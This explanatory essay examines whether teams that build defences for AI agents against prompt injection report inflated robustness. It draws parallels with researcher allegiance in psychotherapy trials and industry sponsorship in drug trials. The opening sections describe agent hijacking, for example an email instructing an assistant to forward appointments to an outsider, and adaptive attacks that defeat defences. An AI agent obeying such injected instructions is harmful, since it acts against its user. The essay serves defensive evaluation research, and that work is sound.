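# Developer allegiance bias in tests of AI agent defences

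## Who tests an agent defence, and against which attacks

Developer allegiance bias is the tendency of people who built something, or believe in it, to get better results for it than outsiders get. The word allegiance comes from psychotherapy research, where supporters of one therapy often ran the trials that compared it with another. The same bias could affect tests of software that protects AI agents from attack, because the team that invents a defence usually runs the first test of it, on attacks that the team wrote or picked. To judge how much this inflates the published figures, readers need to know something about the attacks and what the figures count.

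### Agents, injected instructions and defences

An AI agent combines a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with tools that let it do things like read a mailbox, add a calendar entry or pay a bill. If a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request to fetch them. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the messages, and the model then calls another tool or answers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which everything the model receives goes into a single running text. That text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email.

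The stranger's email might contain a line asking the assistant to forward tomorrow's appointments to an outside address. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, so the assistant may comply. This is prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the same thing agent hijacking. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden.

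Defences come in four families, and *PromptArmor* (2025), which presents its own filter, sorts them in much the same way. Prompting changes only the text given to the model, for instance by putting special marks around each email and telling the model to ignore any instruction between them. Training adjusts the model using examples of injected text that it should disregard. Filtering adds a detector, often a second model, that flags or deletes suspicious messages.

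A system-level defence limits what actions an agent may take, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. For example, an agent that summarises mail needs to read messages but not send them, so software outside the model can refuse every call to the sending tool. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the whole system might stay secure even though the model inside it remains vulnerable. However, some tasks need tools that an attacker could use. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the model had to choose its tools before it saw any untrusted text. In 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

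### What an attack success rate counts

Much of the evidence on agent defences comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks and injection tasks (the attacker's goals), and the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs, and the four settings together have 629. The benchmark has since grown, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports 949 pairs.

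The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. In AgentDojo, program code checks for success by inspecting the simulated world after the run, for example to see whether an email was sent or money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

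The definition leaves a lot open, including how many attempts the attacker gets. AgentDojo allows one. When CAISI repeated each of five injection tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. The number 392 is from a jailbreak study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but counted the best of 392 responses for its own method and a single response for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

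Errors by the judge also affect the measured success rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other.

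A benchmark's rules can change the measured attack success rate more than either of these. Agent Security Bench, another popular test, added the attacker's tools to those the agent was about to use, even when the agent had not selected them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed the rule that added these tools, the success rate against an undefended agent fell from about 70% to 9%.

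### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and the best attacker

A static attack is a fixed set of attack texts written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is one that a person or program has adjusted to that defence, using knowledge of it or feedback from it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), for example, an automated procedure revises the injected text based on the result of each attempt. Defences that let through few of AgentDojo's built-in attacks let through up to 50% of these adaptive ones.

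CAISI found a larger increase in attack success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI staff and red teamers (people assigned to break a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time.

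When they released AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence against any specific attack. They meant the benchmark as a framework to which others would add adaptive attacks, but many users have treated it as a fixed set of tests. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated optimisation, while defence papers still tested mainly against simple hand-written templates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on twelve defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect on weaker tests.

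A defence should be judged by the strongest attack against it, because an attacker searches for text that defeats the defence and can reuse it once found. The quantity of interest is therefore the maximum of s(a) over all attacks a within the attacker's means, where s(a) is the success rate of attack a. A drug trial can instead estimate an average effect, E[Y₁ − Y₀], the expected difference between a patient's outcome with the drug and without it, because nobody is searching for the patients on whom the drug fails. Any test of a defence tries only some of the possible attacks, so the highest success rate it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, aside from sampling noise and judging errors.

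This makes the comparison with medicine awkward. A second drug trial may give a better or worse result than the first, but a second round of attacks on an unchanged defence, added to the first, can only leave the worst known result the same or make it worse. Some difference between builders' and later testers' results would therefore appear even if the builders had no bias, because the later testers add to the earlier search and may search for longer.

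Most real attackers are arguably much weaker than the best possible attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept this point for filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attempts. A low success rate for static attacks can be decent evidence that a defence stops such attempts, but it is poor evidence that the defence is robust.

### Four roles, and who holds them

Every published success rate requires someone to build the defence, write the attack, make the benchmark, and decide what counts as success, either by writing checking code or by labelling cases. One person can do all four jobs, or four separate groups can do one each.

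*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports a 1.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo for a model trained to resist injection. Outsiders had supplied everything in that test except the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) contributed only an attack, aimed at Progent, a system-level defence built by others. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built both a defence and an attack. AgentDojo's stock attack got past their filter in 0% of cases, so they wrote a three-stage attack whose last stage has a language model rewrite the injection over ten rounds with knowledge of the defence. This attack got past the filter in 30% of the Slack cases.

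In the most extreme case, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a single author wrote the rules for a tool that checks an agent's commands before they run, the 300 scenarios used to test it, and the labels giving the correct verdict for each. Yang reports 95.0% agreement between the tool and the labels. Agreement was 96.7% on a further 630 scenarios, but wherever one of these exposed a missing rule, Yang had added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The paper discloses this and discusses the danger of "self-refereeing".

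| Test | Defence | Attack | Benchmark | Success judge | Roles held by the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-SecAlign* on AgentDojo | own | others' | others' | others' | one |
| Narisetty and colleagues on Progent | others' | own | others' | others' | one |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, staged attack | own | own | others' | others' | two |
| Yang on AgentTrust | own | own | own | own | four |

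Some researchers' careers don't fit neatly into the table. Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, listed first and last on the AgentDojo paper, later co-wrote CaMeL, a system-level defence whose headline results are on AgentDojo. Chawin Sitawarin helped create StruQ, a training defence, and was later on the team led by Nasr and Carlini that broke it.

The attack column does not separate self-built attacks, which the defence's own team wrote, from self-chosen attacks, which others wrote but the team picked and configured. *Progent* (2025) used self-chosen attacks from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it also used self-built adaptive attacks.

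Configuration alone can halve the success rate of a borrowed attack, which makes such attacks less safe as evidence than they may seem. AgentDojo's standard injection addresses the model and the user by name. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a success rate of 45.8% when neutral wording replaced the names, and about 23% when either name was wrong. The choice of setting also matters, since the same attack reached 92% in the Slack suite, far above its overall rate.

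Developers can build strong attacks against their own defences. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying to break their own work, since they are often best placed to know where it is weak. But they also have the least reason to keep looking for weaknesses once the attack success rate is low.

A tester has allegiance to a defence if they created it or believe in it, whether or not anyone is paying them. This differs from sponsorship bias, the tendency for studies paid for by a product's maker to favour the product. A doctoral student testing her own filter on a public grant has allegiance but no commercial sponsor, while a contract laboratory testing a vendor's filter has a sponsor but may have no opinion about the filter. When a company tests its own product, both are present, and the data rarely allow anyone to separate their effects.

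### Measuring the difference

Studies of allegiance and sponsorship report their results using several measures. Suppose that 80 of 100 company-funded trials favour a drug, compared with 60 of 100 independent trials. The risk ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33. The odds are the number of favourable results per unfavourable one, so the odds ratio is (80/20) / (60/40) = 2.67. The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare, but when it is common, reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" exaggerates the difference.

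For outcomes measured on a scale, such as a depression score, researchers use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). If the averages differ by four points and the standard deviation is eight, the standardised mean difference is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

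A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together across a set of studies, such as how strongly the researchers favoured a therapy and how well it did. Its square is the variance explained, the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other. An r of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance, but it corresponds to a standardised mean difference of about 0.63 between two groups of equal size.

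The robustness gap is the difference between the attack success rate that a defence's developers report and the rate that a later tester finds. In an invented example, the developers report 5 successful attacks in 100 scenarios and an outside team finds 60 in 100. The gap is 55 percentage points, and the odds ratio is (60/40) / (5/95), or 28.5. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55 approximates a standardised mean difference, here about 1.8, which allows a rough comparison with clinical research.

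The odds ratio is unstable near zero, where most builders' figures lie. A rise from 1% to 56% is 55 percentage points, but the odds ratio is 126. If the builders report 0%, it is infinite. The usual fix adds half a case to every count, but the result then depends on how many scenarios the builders ran. If the outsiders report 60 successful attacks in 100, a builders' result of 0 in 100 gives an odds ratio of about 300, and 0 in 1,000 gives about 3,000. Percentage points are the steadier unit for defences. In either unit, the two teams' results are comparable only if both used the same scenarios, success rule and number of attempts. If the builders allowed one attempt per scenario and the outsiders allowed 25, part of the 55-point gap comes from the extra attempts.

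## Psychotherapy trials run by supporters of one therapy

In 1975 the psychologist Lester Luborsky suggested that researchers who believe in one psychotherapy may unintentionally distort trials in its favour. Psychologists have been trying to measure this effect since. Their work is relevant to tests of agent defences because a therapy's supporters rarely have a manufacturer paying them, so psychologists can study allegiance largely without the sponsorship that complicates drug trials.

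A typical trial randomly assigns patients to two therapies, or to one therapy and a waiting list, and compares their symptoms afterwards. In a drug trial, doctors can hand out identical pills without knowing which ones contain the drug. Therapists have to know which therapy they are delivering, as *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* (2026), the plan for a trial of hypnotherapy, points out. Their preferences may affect how well they deliver it. Patients also have a fair idea of which treatment they are getting, and they often rate their own symptoms. An interviewer who scores symptoms at the end can stay unaware of which treatment each patient received, but only if nobody reveals it.

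### Rating a researcher's allegiance

The usual way to measure allegiance is reprint analysis, in which raters read the introduction and methods of a published trial and score how strongly its authors favour each therapy. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) used a scale from 0 to 3 in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* A therapy scores 0 if the authors only mention it, 1 if the evidence for it is mixed, and 2 if they cite evidence that it works and briefly explain why. Signs of a 3 include a prediction that the therapy will do better and a description at least ten lines long. A therapy that one of the authors developed automatically scores 3. The raters then subtract the lowest score in the trial from the others, so a team that favours both therapies equally has a relative allegiance of zero.

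Raters mostly agree on whether researchers show allegiance to a therapy. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015), two people independently rated 240 trials and agreed on 216. A bigger problem than disagreement is that researchers normally write up a trial after seeing its results. A team whose therapy has just outperformed another may describe it more enthusiastically, in which case the allegiance rating partly reflects the result it is supposed to predict. Having invented the therapy is a safer sign of allegiance, because that happened before the trial began.

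Raters can also ask people about a researcher's allegiance. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, added ratings by the researchers themselves and by colleagues who knew them well. Colleagues may know of a preference that the paper hides, but they may also know which therapy did better. Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, distrust both kinds of interview because researchers may be unaware of their bias or unwilling to admit it.

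### From 69% of the variance to 7%

Luborsky and colleagues applied all three measures to 29 studies that compared treatments. Each measure correlated with the results, and together they explained 69% of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of 0.83. Later estimates are far smaller. Sampling error can explain only part of the difference, because a rough 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 across 29 studies runs from 0.67 to 0.92, or from 44% to 84% of the variance.

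The choice of measures probably matters more. The colleagues' ratings and the self-ratings agreed only moderately, so each may have captured something the other missed, and a combination of three measures can explain more than the single reprint score most later reviews use. Hindsight may have inflated all three measures. The age of the trials could matter too. *What is the investigator allegiance effect* (Thase, 1999) argued that allegiance is mostly a proxy for a team's expertise with a new therapy and for the low credibility of the comparison treatment, so the effect should be largest early in a therapy's history. A 1995 review of cognitive therapy for depression by Gaffan and colleagues fits this. According to Maddox and Berle, it found that allegiance predicted half of the variation in outcomes in trials from before 1987 but had no strong effect in later ones.

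*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) gives the broadest estimate of the link between allegiance and outcome. It combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) and corrected for trials that appeared in more than one. The average correlation was 0.262, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance in outcomes. The correlation persisted across types of treatment, types of patient and ways of measuring allegiance.

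If a therapy's supporters ran half of all trials and neutral teams ran the other half, this correlation would correspond to a standardised mean difference of 0.54 (d = 2r / √(1 − r²)), conventionally a medium effect. Assuming a normal spread of results, a randomly chosen supporters' trial would give the therapy a better result than a randomly chosen neutral trial about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if allegiance had no effect.

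The 0.54 is measured in standard deviations of results across trials, which usually vary less than patients do within a trial. It therefore does not mean that patients in the supporters' trials improve by an extra half of a standard deviation. If trial results had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the patients' scale, an invented but plausible figure, the extra benefit would be 0.54 × 0.3, or about 0.16 of a patient-level standard deviation. The two scales are easy to confuse because correlations of similar size are found between trials and between patients. For differences between patients, Fluckiger et al. (2018) report a correlation of 0.278, or a standardised difference of 0.579, between outcome and the quality of the working relationship with the therapist.

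Dragioti and colleagues measured the inflation in patients' outcomes using 30 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews. Within each meta-analysis, they compared trials that had an allegiant author with trials that had none. The trials tested a therapy against a control such as a waiting list, usual care or medication. On average, the odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in trials with an allegiant author (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66).

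The 30% inflation that Dragioti and colleagues report is an increase in the odds ratio. If 30% of untreated patients recover and neutral trials find an odds ratio of 2, then 46% of treated patients recover in those trials. Allegiant trials would find an odds ratio of 2.62 and a recovery rate of 53%. The inflation is about 0.15 as a standardised mean difference. Falkenström and colleagues, using a largely different set of trials, found that each point of relative allegiance added 0.10 to the difference between therapies, so the maximum of three points would add 0.30.

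Results varied widely around the average. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the allegiant trials had the smaller effects. The ratio rose to 2.39, equivalent to a standardised difference of about 0.48, where an author had both developed the therapy and supervised or trained the therapists. This is the closest match to a team that invents an agent defence and also tests it. But the figure comes from six meta-analyses, and its confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.99.

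Dragioti and colleagues had to drop nine of the 41 Cochrane reviews that met their inclusion criteria because every trial in them had an allegiant author. Readers would struggle to notice such allegiance from the papers. In a companion study, which Maddox and Berle cite, the same group rated 793 of 1,198 trials as allegiant, and only 25 of those disclosed it. People who pool trials often have a stake as well. The National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*, a commentary on both papers, reports that 50 of the 146 meta-analyses in the companion study had an author who had also co-written an allegiant trial in the analysis.

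### The true-efficacy objection

A correlation between allegiance and outcome does not necessarily indicate bias. If one therapy really is better, good researchers will come to prefer it after reading the evidence, and their trials will show that it works better. On this true-efficacy hypothesis, the results cause the allegiance. Winter (2010), in *allegiance revisited*, notes that apparent differences between therapies may almost disappear once reviewers adjust for allegiance. If the true-efficacy hypothesis is right, that adjustment removes real differences.

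In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested whether allegiance correlates with outcome only because researchers favour the better therapy. They gathered 29 comparisons, from 20 studies, between different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which they took to be equally effective. If the hypothesis were right, the correlation should be zero among equally effective therapies, but allegiance still explained 12% of the variance.

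This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it depends on the therapies being equally effective. The evidence that they are comes from trials like the ones suspected of bias, and biases in opposite directions could cancel out and hide a real difference. The results also varied little, so 12% of the variance is small in absolute terms.

The design also cannot rule out that a team is more skilled at delivering its own therapy. In that case its patients really do benefit more, although patients elsewhere may not. This explanation applies less to software, because a filter for an AI agent runs the same code whoever tests it, though its developers may know better how to configure it.

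In *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, Zimmerman and Marcus (2024) did not assume that the therapies were equally effective. They found 19 pairs of trials in which two teams with opposite allegiances had compared the same two therapies for the same disorder. If one therapy is truly better, it should do better in both trials. They counted a pair as evidence of bias if each team found its own therapy superior, or if one team did and the other found no difference. Ten of the 19 pairs met this test. In the dissertation behind the paper, *Allegiance Association or Bias?* (Zimmerman, 2021), five of the seven most closely matched pairs met it, and true efficacy was the best explanation for a minority of the 19.

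If each trial were equally likely to favour one therapy, the other or neither, about six of the 19 pairs would show one of these patterns by chance, so finding ten is less striking than it sounds. The closely matched pairs are more persuasive, but there are only seven of them. Together with the 2012 result, they make it likely that allegiance distorts some trials, but it remains unclear how much of the overall correlation is due to distortion.

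### Reviews that found little or no effect

Several reviews of particular therapies have found no clear allegiance effect. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, is the most studied. Maddox and Berle report that in a 2010 meta-analysis by Tolin, CBT still had an advantage after adjustment for allegiance. Dragioti and colleagues found almost no inflation for CBT, with a ratio of 1.07. The ratio was 1.44 for supportive therapy and counselling and 2.35 for a mixed group of other therapies.

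Maddox and Berle reviewed trials of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for PTSD. Across 17 trials that compared it with another active treatment, the estimated effect of a one-point rise in allegiance was between −0.05 and 0.19. But they had rated allegiance as small to negligible in most of the trials, so there was too little variation to detect an effect easily.

*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, which centre on an empathic relationship with the patient, with other approaches. Most of the researchers did not favour the humanistic therapies. Allegiance made a significant difference in two of five outcome comparisons, and Schünemann and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of an effect. For symptoms at the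 end of treatment, the humanistic therapies' disadvantage was 0.18 standard deviations smaller in studies with no clear allegiance against them. That is close to the inflation Dragioti and colleagues found, but the 47 studies were too few to distinguish it from zero. At follow-up the difference was 0.21 and statistically significant.

The most recent meta-analysis, *Is there an allegiance bias on the efficacy of systemic therapy?* (Braus, Flückiger and Gräfenkämper, 2026), also found mixed results. Systemic therapy treats a patient's problems as part of a family or other set of relationships. Allegiance played a role in studies of children and adolescents, but in studies of adults the general risk of bias in a study's methods mattered instead.

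Reviewers also have allegiances. In their 2013 synthesis, Munder and colleagues found that the size of the correlation depended on whether the reviewers who carried out a meta-analysis believed in allegiance bias. The National Elf Service commentary raises a similar concern about Bruce Wampold, who devised the rating scale that Dragioti and colleagues used. Wampold argues that all psychotherapies work through the same common factors, and allegiance bias would support his view by explaining why some appear to do better. He also co-wrote the 2012 test of the true-efficacy hypothesis. None of this refutes the findings, but some of the evidence for allegiance bias comes from people committed to the idea. Researchers who make their names by breaking other people's defences can be suspected of a similar bias.

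### How a preference reaches the results

Allegiance bias is more credible if there is evidence of how a researcher's preference could affect the results. Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, looked for such evidence in 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD. They scored each comparison on features such as randomisation, outcome assessment, the number of patients per therapist and how evenly it treated the two therapies. Allegiance and outcome were more strongly related in comparisons with poor methods. Part of the relationship was also explained by conceptual quality, meaning roughly whether each group received a properly developed treatment. Researchers tended to test a better version of the therapy they preferred, which tended to produce better outcomes.

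In *Biases in research* (2016), Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues describe how a trial's design can favour one therapy. In a 2010 trial for adolescents with PTSD, the CBT therapists had five days of training from a world expert. The psychodynamic therapists in the comparison group had two days with one of the study's authors. They were also told not to address the trauma directly, although established psychodynamic treatments for PTSD do so. An older review cited by Leichsenring and colleagues found a similar pattern with placebos. When the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum tested his own method, the placebo groups did considerably worse than in other people's trials.

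In tests of agent defences, the attack plays the same role as the comparison therapy. A developer can make a defence look good without falsifying anything by testing it against a weak attack, just as a therapist can make a favoured therapy look good by comparing it with a weakened version of its rival.

Researchers' allegiance can also bias a trial through their choice of therapists. Falkenström and colleagues reviewed 39 trases in which the same therapists delivered both treatments, a design meant to cancel out differences between therapists. This design doesn't prevent bias if all the therapists prefer the same treatment. In one trial, the researchers admitted that their CBT-trained therapists had to use methods they considered ineffective. Only one of the 39 teams measured what its therapists believed, and another five tried to recruit therapists without a preference. All six teams had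 a relative allegiance of zero, while the rest averaged 2.1 out of 3. Because no team that favoured one treatment took either step, Falkenström and colleagues could not test whether these steps reduce the bias.

Many trials have outsiders check recordings to see whether therapists followed the treatment manual. Dragioti and colleagues found no inflation in trials with such checks (a ratio of 0.99), but did find it in trials without them (a ratio of 1.54). Falkenström and colleagues are sceptical of these checks because almost 70% of the trials they reviewed had formal ones, and only one trial reported a problem. A therapist can also follow the manual without enthusiasm. Leichsenring and colleagues add that if the manual leaves out the active part of a therapy, following it perfectly makes things worse.

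Unblinded rating could also matter, since an interviewer who knows which therapy a patient received and hopes it works may score an ambiguous answer generously. Munder and colleagues included outcome assessment in their 2011 quality score, but the mediator they reported was the quality of the treatments.

Selective reporting can favour the researchers' preferred therapy even when the trial itself was fair. Leichsenring and colleagues discuss a 2009 trial that compared cognitive therapy with supportive therapy for borderline personality disorder and found no difference on its main outcome. The researchers ran 39 further tests without correcting for their number, and six favoured cognitive therapy. If there were no true difference, about one of the 39 would do so by chance, although false positives can cluster when measures are related. In their published conclusion, the researchers stressed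 the advantages of cognitive therapy. Researchers may also leave whole trials unpublished. Maddox and Berle mention a plan to detect this by looking for allegiance in grant applications and checking which trials were never published, but its results were not available when they wrote.

### Trials run jointly by rival camps

Leichsenring and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing therapies design and run a trial together. Each camp trains and supervises the therapists for its own treatment, so neither can weaken the other's. Falkenström and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, which they call "amicably competitive" teams. Another option is for researchers with no allegiance to any of the treatments to run the trial. Leichsenring and colleagues give the example of a large 1989 trial of treatments for depression.

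Both camps need to help design a trial, even when its therapists' beliefs are balanced. Only one team in Falkenström and colleagues' review measured therapist allegiance, in a trial comparing behavioural with insight-oriented marital therapy. The two therapies did equally well at first, but fewer couples in the insight-oriented group divorced over the next four years. Neil Jacobson, a leading behavioural marital therapist, objected that the insight-oriented manual included generally helpful techniques that the behavioural manual lacked. His camp could have raised this before the trial if it had helped write the manuals.

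There is little direct evidence that joint trials reduce bias. Maddox and Berle cite a 2011 trial by Wilson and colleagues at two sites with different declared allegiances, where outcomes did not differ between the sites. The joint design may have prevented bias, or there may have been no bias to prevent. A 2020 re-analysis of mindfulness therapies by Goldberg and Tucker is more suggestive. Mindfulness had appeared to beat other established treatments, but showed no advantage in trials where allegiance was absent or balanced. Those trials could have differed in other ways too, since nobody had assigned research teams to them at random.

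## Drug and device trials paid for by the manufacturer

Most drug trials have a manufacturer behind them, but psychotherapy trials rarely do. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry pays for 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Medical researchers have compared thousands of sponsored trials with independent ones, far more trials than psychologists have been able to rate for allegiance.

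### The Cochrane review

The standard summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four co-authors updated in 2017. They gathered 75 papers. Each paper compares two groups of drug or device studies, sorted by who paid for them, for instance by counting the favourable results in each group. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

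| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

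The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The figure for harms is too imprecise to show anything. The ratio of 0.83 means that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored papers than in independent ones. If they matched in 90 of 100 independent papers, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored papers.

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored trials favour a drug 1.27 times as often as independent trials do, for example in 635 of 1,000 trials rather than 500. The drug need not look 27% more effective in the sponsored trials. If "favourable" means statistically significant, the ratio also depends on the number of patients. Take a drug whose true standardised mean difference from placebo is 0.30. A trial with 85 patients in each group has about a 50% chance of a significant result, and a trial with 118 in each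 group has about a 63.5% chance. Sponsors could therefore produce the whole ratio without bias by running larger trials, or with bias by running trials of 85 per group that inflated the drug's effect from 0.30 to 0.35.

Telling these apart requires comparing effect sizes. Nineteen papers in the Cochrane review had tried, but their results conflicted and the reviewers could not pool them. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) later pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and compared trials within the same meta-analysis. They divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the rest, so a figure below 1 means that the commercial trials exaggerated the benefit. The average was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no exaggeration.

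The average combined two kinds of study. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that looked only at whether a company paid, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in those that looked at whether the company was likely to have influenced the trial. A ratio of 0.88 means the effect was inflated by about 14%, less than half of the 31% that Dragioti and colleagues found for allegiant authors in psychotherapy. In a larger project, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, much the same group (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) found a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data. So the typical inflation of a drug's effect may be modest even though sponsored trials have favourable results noticeably more often.

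### Why the usual quality checks miss it

Reviewers assess a trial's risk of bias using a standard list of checks: whether the trial assigned patients at random, whether staff could foresee the next patient's group, who knew which treatment a patient was getting (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the authors reported every planned outcome. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these checks, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding. Likewise, in an earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), none of the 13 studies that examined methods rated industry's as poorer.

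Careless methods could not explain the favourable results, so Lundh and his co-authors concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard checks cannot explain. This makes sense, because the checks assess whether a trial compared its two groups fairly, not whether the comparison was a sensible one. A perfectly randomised, double-blind trial of a new drug against half the useful dose of an old one can pass every check. The checks also cannot be applied to unpublished trials.

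Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues for abandoning the notion of funding bias altogether. He starts from Cochrane's definition of bias and uses a case study to argue that nobody should assume that industry-funded studies produce different results. His argument seems right as a warning against dismissing a particular trial because of who paid for it, but a single case study is weak evidence against a pattern across thousands of trials.

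### Rival makers of antipsychotic drugs

When two companies test the same two drugs against each other, it is harder to explain the Cochrane figures by saying that companies pay for trials only of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Heres, Davis and colleagues, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), collected 42 reports of trials that directly compared newer schizophrenia drugs. A maker of one of the drugs had funded 32 of them, and 30 of those had abstracts.

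The team replaced the drug names in each abstract with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsor then scored which drug the abstract favoured, and they agreed on the winner every time. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts. The scale had no midpoint, so if an abstract called the drugs about equal, the doctors gave the win to whichever had minor advantages. Some of the 27 wins may be narrow.

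Trials comparing the same two drugs tended to favour the sponsor's product. Eli Lilly's trials favoured its own olanzapine over risperidone, while trials funded by Janssen, which makes risperidone, mostly favoured risperidone. The overall conclusions that a busy doctor would read in the abstracts were incompatible, although both companies could be right about different outcomes if, for example, one drug relieved more symptoms and the other caused less weight gain.

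Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for design choices that might have helped the sponsor, and the clearest was dose. By the mid-1990s there was evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects without adding benefit. Janssen's own trials used ranges such as 2 to 6 mg. Its competitors consistently used higher doses, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. The speed of dosing also matters. If one drug has to be increased in steps and the other can start at full strength, a short trial will measure the first drug before it has had time to work.

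A sponsor can also put the comparison drug at a disadvantage through the choice of patients. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some newer drugs were tested against it. Patients who had already failed to improve on risperidone could enter those trials and be given it again, and few reports stated whether the researchers had excluded them. The choice of outcome can also determine the result in advance. Heres and colleagues give the example of a company that compares weight gain between its own drug, known to cause little, and a competitor known to cause a lot.

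Researchers also have choices in the analysis. A non-inferiority trial is meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one, and its designers decide how much worse is acceptable. In some of these trials, a drug could pass with just over 60% of the older drug's effect. When patients drop out, researchers can carry each dropout's last score forward or count only the patients who stayed, and some reports emphasised whichever analysis came out significant. Unfavourable results might get one short sentence at the end. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors, which made it look like several independent studies.

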